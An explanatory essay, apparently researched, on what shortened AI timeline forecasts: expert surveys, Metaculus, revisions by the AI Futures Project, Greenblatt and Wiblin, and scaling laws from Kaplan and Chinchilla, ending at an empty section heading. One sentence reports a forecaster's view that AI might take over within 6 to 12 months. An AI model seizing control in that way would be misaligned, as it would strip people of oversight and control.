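# What has shortened AI timelines: the contributions of scaling, multimodal capability and AI-assisted coding

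## What an AI timeline is and how a driver can shorten it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outperforming people at every task. Academics, AI developers and online forecasting communities make them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. People often name three causes, or drivers, of this shift: larger training runs, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and AI systems that write the code used to build AI.

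### Dates, medians and milestones

A careful timeline spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, apparently for the full automation of coding. A crowd forecast on Metaculus, for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of June 2033 in October 2025, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Both ranges extend further after the median than before it, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed indefinitely. News can therefore change the tails of a forecast a good deal without changing the median.

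Forecasts also depend on conditions, which readers tend to leave out when they quote the median. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it. A forecast of when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, also differs from a forecast of when businesses will use it widely or when it will affect employment figures. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

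The milestone matters most because its definition determines which abilities are relevant. The AI Futures Project's milestone, Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition does not require a system to recognise faces or handle physical tools.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is far broader. According to the AI Futures Project, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the medians are 69 years apart. The definition of HLMI can also vary within a single text. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, define HLMI in one place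 as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most human professions as well as a typical person.

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and both depend on sight. The easier one, now titled "weakly general AI", appears in an older copy as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system must

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
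- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Anthony's question is harder. A copy of it on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants may send images and audio files, and the copy on Longterm Wiki also requires robotic assembly of a model car. A system that only read and wrote text might become an Automated Coder, but it could not satisfy either Metaculus question. An advance in machine vision should therefore move the Metaculus forecasts more than the Automated Coder forecast.

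Small differences in a threshold matter too. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that when a median is only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the time until that median. She distinguishes three thresholds by asking what would happen to a sector if it lost either its people or its AI. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Automated Coder is in effect parity for programming, so it can arrive while human engineers are still better than AI at important parts of the job.

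### The three proposed drivers

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, teaches the model to predict large amounts of data. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the compute used. The claim that larger training runs shorten timelines rests on this relationship, because a developer with more money has had a fairly dependable way to get a better model. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute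 grows twelvefold.

Scaling now covers reinforcement learning and inference as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference compute is what the trained model uses each time it answers or acts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models use more compute on intermediate steps before they answer. A developer pays for training once per model, but for inference every time the model is used. Evidence that one kind of scaling works does not establish that another does, or that a company can afford to continue scaling.

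The second candidate is multimodal capability, the ability to take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. It could shorten a timeline directly where the milestone includes seeing or hearing, as on Metaculus. It could also shorten one indirectly, if a model that can read a screen takes on office work that a text-only model could not. Progress is uneven. Bengio and colleagues note that in early 2026, systems able to create photorealistic images still struggled to count the objects in an image.

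Unlike scaling and multimodal capability, AI-assisted coding could speed up AI research itself. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, so 2x means they work twice as fast. Because 1x means no help, the AI Futures Project extrapolates the uplift minus one. If faster engineers produce better models, and those models speed the engineers up further, the result could be self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. But coding is only part of research. The AI Futures Project separately models "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and in its model faster coding brings diminishing returns once a company runs short of compute for experiments. A large coding uplift could therefore speed up AI progress only modestly.

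### Two ways of measuring progress

Arguments about these drivers often use two measures. The first, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert five hours, though the model may need far less time. METR's version covers software tasks, so it is closely relevant to Automated Coder but provides little evidence about vision or robotics. Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that most projects lasting months are bundles of shorter tasks, so an AI that handled two-week tasks reliably might, with good record-keeping, make progress on much larger ones.

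The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the research institute Epoch AI and combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It is broader than the time horizon but less intuitive, since nobody can picture a point of ECI. The AI Futures Project ties it to effective compute with a straight-line rule:

ECI = *a* + *b* × log(effective compute)

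The group sets the constants *a* and *b* so that the formula matches the current score and its current rate of growth, about 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds the same number of points. In the made-up case of twelvefold annual growth, that number would be about 14. The rule is a modelling assumption, and the group acknowledges that it is partly circular, because saying that a new method reaches "the same capability" with less compute requires already having a measure of capability.

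### Why fast progress need not shorten a forecast

A forecast already accounts for the progress the forecaster expects, so progress justifies changing the forecast only when it is faster or slower than expected. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and would raise that to 60% if next year's models impress or lower it to 20% if they disappoint. For the 40% to be consistent with those revisions, the forecaster must consider the two outcomes equally likely.

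Time horizons make the point with dates. Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon in February 2025 and the milestone is one working month, 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂(167 ÷ 1) ≈ 7.4 × *d* months

At seven months per doubling, that comes to about 52 months, or mid-2029. At four months per doubling, it comes to about 30 months, or mid-2027. The table also includes a case in which the faster rate lasts only until April 2026.

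| Doubling time | Horizon in April 2026 | One working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | 4 hours | mid-2029 |
| Four months until April 2026, then seven | about 11 hours | mid-2028 |
| Four months throughout | about 11 hours | mid-2027 |

A forecaster who expected the horizon to double every seven months has no reason to change the predicted date if it reaches four hours in April 2026, because that is the expected quadrupling over fourteen months. The remaining wait is shorter only because fourteen months have passed. If the horizon is instead 11 hours, the extra progress brings the date forward by ten or eleven months, even if the old rate returns immediately. The rest of the two-year shift, roughly another year, depends on the faster rate lasting.

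A constant doubling time is an assumption. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around April 2028 and become infinite before the end of 2030. If each took 10% longer, the horizon would not reach 167 hours until early 2031. Some forecasters favour the accelerating version because they expect AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of any length, whereas under steady exponential growth the horizon always stays finite. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter that controls how doubling times change in the AI Futures Project's model could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

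Cotra's forecast illustrates the rule. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. She suspected that recent progress was faster and chose a median of 24, so a nearly fivefold rise over the year would not have changed her forecast. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence she raised her year-end guess to more than 100. The measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was barely above the previous model's score. She gave more weight to the model having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks thought to take people over eight hours. She had initially put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research within the year at 10%. Others persuaded her that this was too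 high, but after the new result she returned to 10%.

Even an unchanged trend can shorten a forecast if the forecaster expected it to weaken. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. He wrote in advance that he would move towards earlier dates if benchmark trends simply held, as the AI Futures Project recorded. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding progress had been "faster than we expected", and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved about a year and a half earlier.

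Not all of that came from AI getting better. METR had also revised its test suite, and Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. He made it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, but forecasts can also change with hardly any news about AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, mainly because the group had corrected how it modelled the effect of automation on AI research.

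### Three questions to ask of a driver

Judging whether a driver has shortened timelines involves three questions that are easily confused: whether it raised capability, whether it did so faster than forecasters had expected, and whether the gain will continue.

Evidence on the first is the easiest to get, for example by comparing models trained with more and less compute. The second needs a record of what people expected beforehand. Someone who trusted the scaling laws and foresaw the spending on larger training runs had no reason to be surprised by better models, unless the spending or the efficiency gains exceeded their forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both advanced faster than assumed in an influential 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, and updating those inputs moves its date for human-level AI from around 2040 to about a decade earlier.

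People who agree on the first two can still disagree on the third. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and data, but Lifland estimates the current doubling time at 4.5 months and Kokotajlo at 4. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes the difference to giving more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend. In the worked example, that half-month difference changes the final date by less than four months. They also disagree about how reliable an Automated Coder must be and how long its tasks would take a person, which measuring the current trend cannot settle.

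## How far forecasts have moved and the reasons forecasters gave

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive have moved much earlier since 2016, though unevenly and with some reversals. Most of the shift among surveyed AI researchers happened within about a year. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, giving different reasons each time.

### Surveys of AI researchers

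The longest record is a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 50% date was 36.6 years away, or about 2059. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that a fourth survey put it at 2042.

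The expected wait therefore fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the first survey and the last. The other 19 come from a change in the forecast itself, and 12 of them came between 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys, which makes them an obvious explanation for the shift, but the surveys cannot confirm it. Each survey draws a new sample, so no respondent is explaining a change of mind, and part of the shift could come from differences in who replied. There were 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth survey.

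The fourth survey's organisers published it in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, when the coding systems that led other forecasters to change their forecasts in 2026 did not yet exist. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find respondents.

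A more recent panel gives later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting track records. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), and a median without that assumption would be later. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

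### Metaculus and the fall of 2022

Metaculus forecasts have shortened more than the researchers' have. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on its two general-AI questions had fallen from 50 years to five as of 2025, though they do not date the earlier figure. The five-year figure is too short for the harder question, which requires robotic assembly as well as a long Turing test. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that the median for that question at the start of 2025 was July 2031, six and a half years away.

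The Metaculus median then moved later, reaching November 2033 by January 2026. By July 2026 it had fallen to October 2032, still more than a year later than at the start of 2025. The median for the easier question, on "weakly general AI", also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028.

People often attribute the 2022 drop in Metaculus forecasts to three models released that spring: PaLM, a very large language model from Google; DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator; and Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. If they are right, this is some of the best evidence that multimodal capability shortened timelines, because two of the three models worked with images.

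The story remains unconfirmed. Testing it would require the community median from the days before and after each release, and what forecasters wrote at the time. Even if the median fell on those dates, the fall would be hard to interpret, because the three models appeared within about six weeks of each other and PaLM's main novelty was its size. The researcher survey, which ran that summer after all three releases, provides a partial check. Its date for HLMI was only two years earlier than in 2016, so published AI researchers as a group had not yet changed their forecast much. Metaculus forecasters are different people and may have reacted more strongly.

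### Forecasters who changed direction

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often and in public. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. The other authors had later medians, although many readers took 2027 to be the group's median. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

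According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, when the group moved its coding forecast to later dates in December 2025, some newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old mode with the new median. After moving to earlier dates in April 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their August forecasts as slightly shorter but not much changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

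The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

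Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reversed direction. He has repeatedly estimated the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. His record is easier to interpret because the event and date stay the same, which removes the effect of time passing. He put the chance at 25% at the start of 2025, 15% later that year and about 26% in spring 2026, so comparing only his first and last estimates would show almost no change.

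| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast, by when it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | HLMI | 2016: 2061; 2022: 2059; 2023: 2047; December 2024: 2042 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | All occupations automatable | 2022: 2164; 2023: 2116; December 2024: 2098 |
| Metaculus | Harder general-AI question | January 2025: July 2031; October 2025: June 2033; January 2026: November 2033; July 2026: October 2032 |
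| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026: August 2028, later than in August 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Spring 2026: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | December 2025: late 2029; April 2026: mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | December 2025: 2032; April 2026: mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026: about the end of 2028; November 2026: 2027 |
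| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Before November 2026: about 2030; November 2026: 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | January 2025: 25%; later in 2025: 15%; spring 2026: about 26% |

### Why forecasts moved later in 2025

Greenblatt's reason was that scaling had delivered less than he thought it might. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled thinking that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could produce a jump, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by then. Companies scaled up both, but no very large jump followed.

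AI had still improved faster than before. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. He moved his forecast later anyway, because he had thought there was a substantial chance of even faster progress. The steady progress reassured him that AI was not about to stall, and the probability he gave to full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

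In January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explained the change in mood more broadly for 80,000 Hours. Companies had trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. People in the industry had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly did not. Analysts also concluded that much of the improvement came from giving models more computing time per question, which costs money at every use. Both concerns were about how far scaling could go. Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had found something new to scale each time an older method gave diminishing returns.

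The December revision came from changes to the forecasting model that did not depend on AI progress falling short of expectations. The AI Futures Project assumed smaller speedups of AI research before coding is fully automated. Wiblin adds that the earlier model had left out the tendency of discoveries to become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and that correcting this alone added one or two years.

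### Why forecasts moved earlier in 2026

By April 2026 the evidence from coding had become much stronger. New measurements persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland that time horizons were doubling in less than the 5.5 months they had previously assumed. The AI Futures Project also pointed to the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. The group gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was close.

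Greenblatt changed his forecast for similar reasons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that two successive rounds of models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded his expectations. He would have given little weight to a single round, since some variation is normal. He also saw AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. He had predicted that time horizons on such projects would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thought the ratio was about 20.

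Many of the tasks he has in mind run entirely on text commands, so multimodal progress probably explains little of the surprise. Two of his other reasons correspond to scaling and AI-assisted coding. He expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, mostly for pretraining, and he thought it plausible that AI able to do such tasks would speed up AI research. He saw AI's judgement improving more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, which limited how far he moved his forecast.

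Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, went through his own reasons one at a time. He recorded the episode on 3 July. Five developments had moved him towards earlier dates:

- useful AI agents arrived about a year before he had expected;
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted;
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research;
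- Anthropic's Mythos model, apparently trained from scratch at a much larger size, put capabilities about three months ahead of the previous trend;
- giving models more computing time had turned out cheaper, relative to human labour, than he had believed in January.

Scaling accounts for the fourth and fifth of these and probably much of the first, since Wiblin knew of no better explanation for the new agents than more data, compute and reinforcement learning. With the fifth, he also withdrew one of the reasons he had given for the longer forecasts of 2025. The third is a claim about AI-assisted research. Revenue fits none of the three drivers, but it supports scaling indirectly because it pays for training and encourages investors to fund more chips.

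AI remained poor at messy real-world work such as running a café, which Wiblin took as a reason for longer timelines. He was unsure what to make of an original mathematical result from an OpenAI model. Time horizons doubled every four months, but this did not change his forecast because he had expected that rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a slower rate, so they took the same trend as a reason to shorten their timelines. On balance, Wiblin's forecast moved about one year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he found that imaginable and 2028 plausible.

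Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, gave a different kind of reason in March 2026. In a statement that Wiblin quotes, written in a personal capacity, he placed the world at about the 90th percentile of his own 2021 timelines, apparently meaning that AI had advanced about as quickly as in the fastest tenth of the outcomes he then imagined. He also wrote that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". His point was that no strong quantitative evidence remained against the early dates. This is a weaker claim than saying that the evidence favours them, but it could still shorten the forecast of someone who had ruled them out on quantitative evidence.

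The November revision was based mostly on AI's effect on AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. If METR is right, AI had this effect by November, which even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance.

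It is also a single estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI Futures warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors. However, it tried several methods. Extending recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while its full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Some of the simpler methods assumed no further acceleration from automation, so the early dates do not depend entirely on AI continuing to speed up its own development.

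Others who read the same report drew different conclusions. The blogger Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi himself put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagreed with the short forecasts altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume.

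| Forecaster and date | Direction | Main reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Later | More reinforcement learning and larger runs brought no large jump | Scaling |
| Wiblin on the mood of 2025 | Later | Reasoning skills did not carry over; computing time was costly | Scaling |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Later | Smaller assumed speedups before full coding automation | Changed model |
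| Christiano, March 2026 | Earlier | No strong evidence left against early dates | Loss of contrary evidence |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Earlier | Surprising results on large software tasks; more pretraining expected | Coding ability; scaling |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Earlier | Faster growth in time horizons; a lower bar for Automated Coder | Coding ability; changed threshold |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Earlier | Agents, revenue, faster research, a larger model, cheaper computing time | Scaling; AI-assisted research; revenue |
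| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue | Changed model |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Earlier | METR's estimate that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's progress | AI-assisted research |

None of these reasons concerns images, sound or video. Most of these forecasters were predicting the automation of coding or AI research, which depend little on sight, so multimodal progress may still have changed other forecasts. The Metaculus questions do describe AI systems that need sight, but a crowd median does not include the forecasters' reasons.

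In the table, coding is both a measure of AI progress and a possible cause of it. In April 2026 it was mainly a measure. The milestone was automated programming, so models' improvement at programming would have shortened the forecast even if AI-written code had no effect on how fast AI improves. In November the forecasters believed that AI was already speeding up its own improvement, which is the claim relevant to coding as a cause. However, METR's estimate covers all the help AI gives to research, not just coding.

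### What limits the record

The forecasts in the first table concern different milestones, and subtracting one date from another can mislead. In early 2026, Greenblatt's median for AI that dominates top human experts was about three and a half years after his median for parity in AI research, as Cotra defines it. But he expected the actual gap to be about 1.75 years, assuming parity came before 2035. Both forecasts include some chance of very long delays, which push the later median out further. He also expected a shorter gap if parity came early.

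Two people can also seem to disagree when they have defined AGI differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. An online poll in October 2026 surveyed 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22% of them thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. A poll that small is weak evidence about what researchers believe, but because about a fifth of respondents thought such AI already existed, they were plainly not answering the same question as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

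Wording affects forecasts even within one survey. In December 2024 researchers put HLMI at 2042 and the automation of all occupations at 2098. Portfolio reports that the organisers cannot fully explain this 56-year gap, which was 105 years in 2022. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but rewording could explain that shift only if the questions changed between them.

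Sarma and colleagues consider the trend more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But agreement among the individual forecasts of 2026 is closer to one piece of evidence than to several, because Greenblatt, Wiblin and the AI Futures forecasters all relied on METR's measurements and read one another's work. When Kokotajlo estimated how quickly coding uplift was growing in August, he gave some weight to the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

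Many of these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project made that condition explicit only in August 2026. Its earlier supporting material had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had in practice assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between its forecasts from before and after that date could therefore come from a change in the question. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly exclude the effects of aggressive government action but include those of ordinary regulation. The Metaculus questions resolve according to what actually happens, so a long pause in AI development would move their medians later even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology.

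## The case that larger training runs shortened timelines

People who credit scaling with shortening timelines argue that a model's capability follows its effective compute and that effective compute has grown faster than earlier forecasts assumed. They often use OpenAI's GPT models as a yardstick. By one rough estimate, GPT-4 used about 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, another 300,000-fold increase would take about five years, so a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 could exist by about 2028.

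### From compute to loss

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻², or 13.5%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models' loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the size, data or compute by a fixed factor cut the loss by the same percentage each time, provided the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplied it by about 0.89. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. The trends held up to the largest scales tested, although the researchers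 noted that the loss must eventually level off.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute budget with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

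Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵃ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other.

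The constants depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a public collection of web pages called C4, with *E* = 1.87, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and both exponents equal to 0.353. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, this gives

1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 ≈ 2.025

Only the last two terms can shrink. With ten times the compute, *N* and *D* each grow by a factor of √10, and both terms fall by a third.

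| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the minimum | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ operations | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.155 | 2.025 | 13.2% |
| Ten times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.973 | 13.9% |
| A hundred times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.938 | 14.4% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by only 2.6%, and the next lowers it by less. But the reducible part of the loss falls by a third each time, so developers could plan expensive runs with some confidence.

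The formula also shows how a better method can substitute for compute. With the same constants, Gopher's size and data give a loss of about 2.050. A run that balanced size and data could have matched that loss with around half of Gopher's compute, so correcting the balance improved algorithmic efficiency.

Predictions become less reliable when they extend far beyond the models used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and found that its errors in predicting larger ones grew with the gap in compute. Developers also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

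### From loss to a date

The loss formula does not predict when a model will be built or what it will be able to do. According to the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute the milestone requires and when a developer will be able to afford that much.

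In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew the amount, so she used quantities from biology as reference points. The lowest was the computation a human brain does before adulthood, around 10²⁴ operations, assuming it performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. Four other anchors gave requirements between these, three of them based on how much training a neural network as powerful as a brain might need.

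Cotra weighted each anchor to produce a probability distribution for the compute required. She then projected computing prices, developers' willingness to spend and algorithmic progress to estimate when affordable compute would overtake that requirement. Her median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

Faster growth in effective compute brings the forecast date forward and reduces the effect of errors in the estimated compute requirement, which is very uncertain. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, the milestone arrives more than six years later than forecast when effective compute grows threefold a year, but only three years later when it grows tenfold.

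In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 to around 35%, for several reasons. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI somewhat, putting more emphasis on AI that could automate AI research. She thought it more plausible that a model could learn long tasks from training on short ones, which needs far less compute. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a larger model in the style of GPT-3 would be enough, and expected investment to rise as AI became more useful. Finally, deep learning had kept improving without a clear failure, sometimes surprisingly fast.

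Most of these reasons concern how much compute is needed, or whether deep learning will work at all. They support the claim that scaling became more credible, but they are weak evidence that compute grew faster than she expected.

The stronger evidence for unexpectedly fast growth comes from algorithms. Cotra's report assumed that algorithmic improvements would halve the required compute every two to three years, equivalent to 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Most later estimates are at least twice that. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also assumed slower growth than occurred.

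### How fast effective compute has grown

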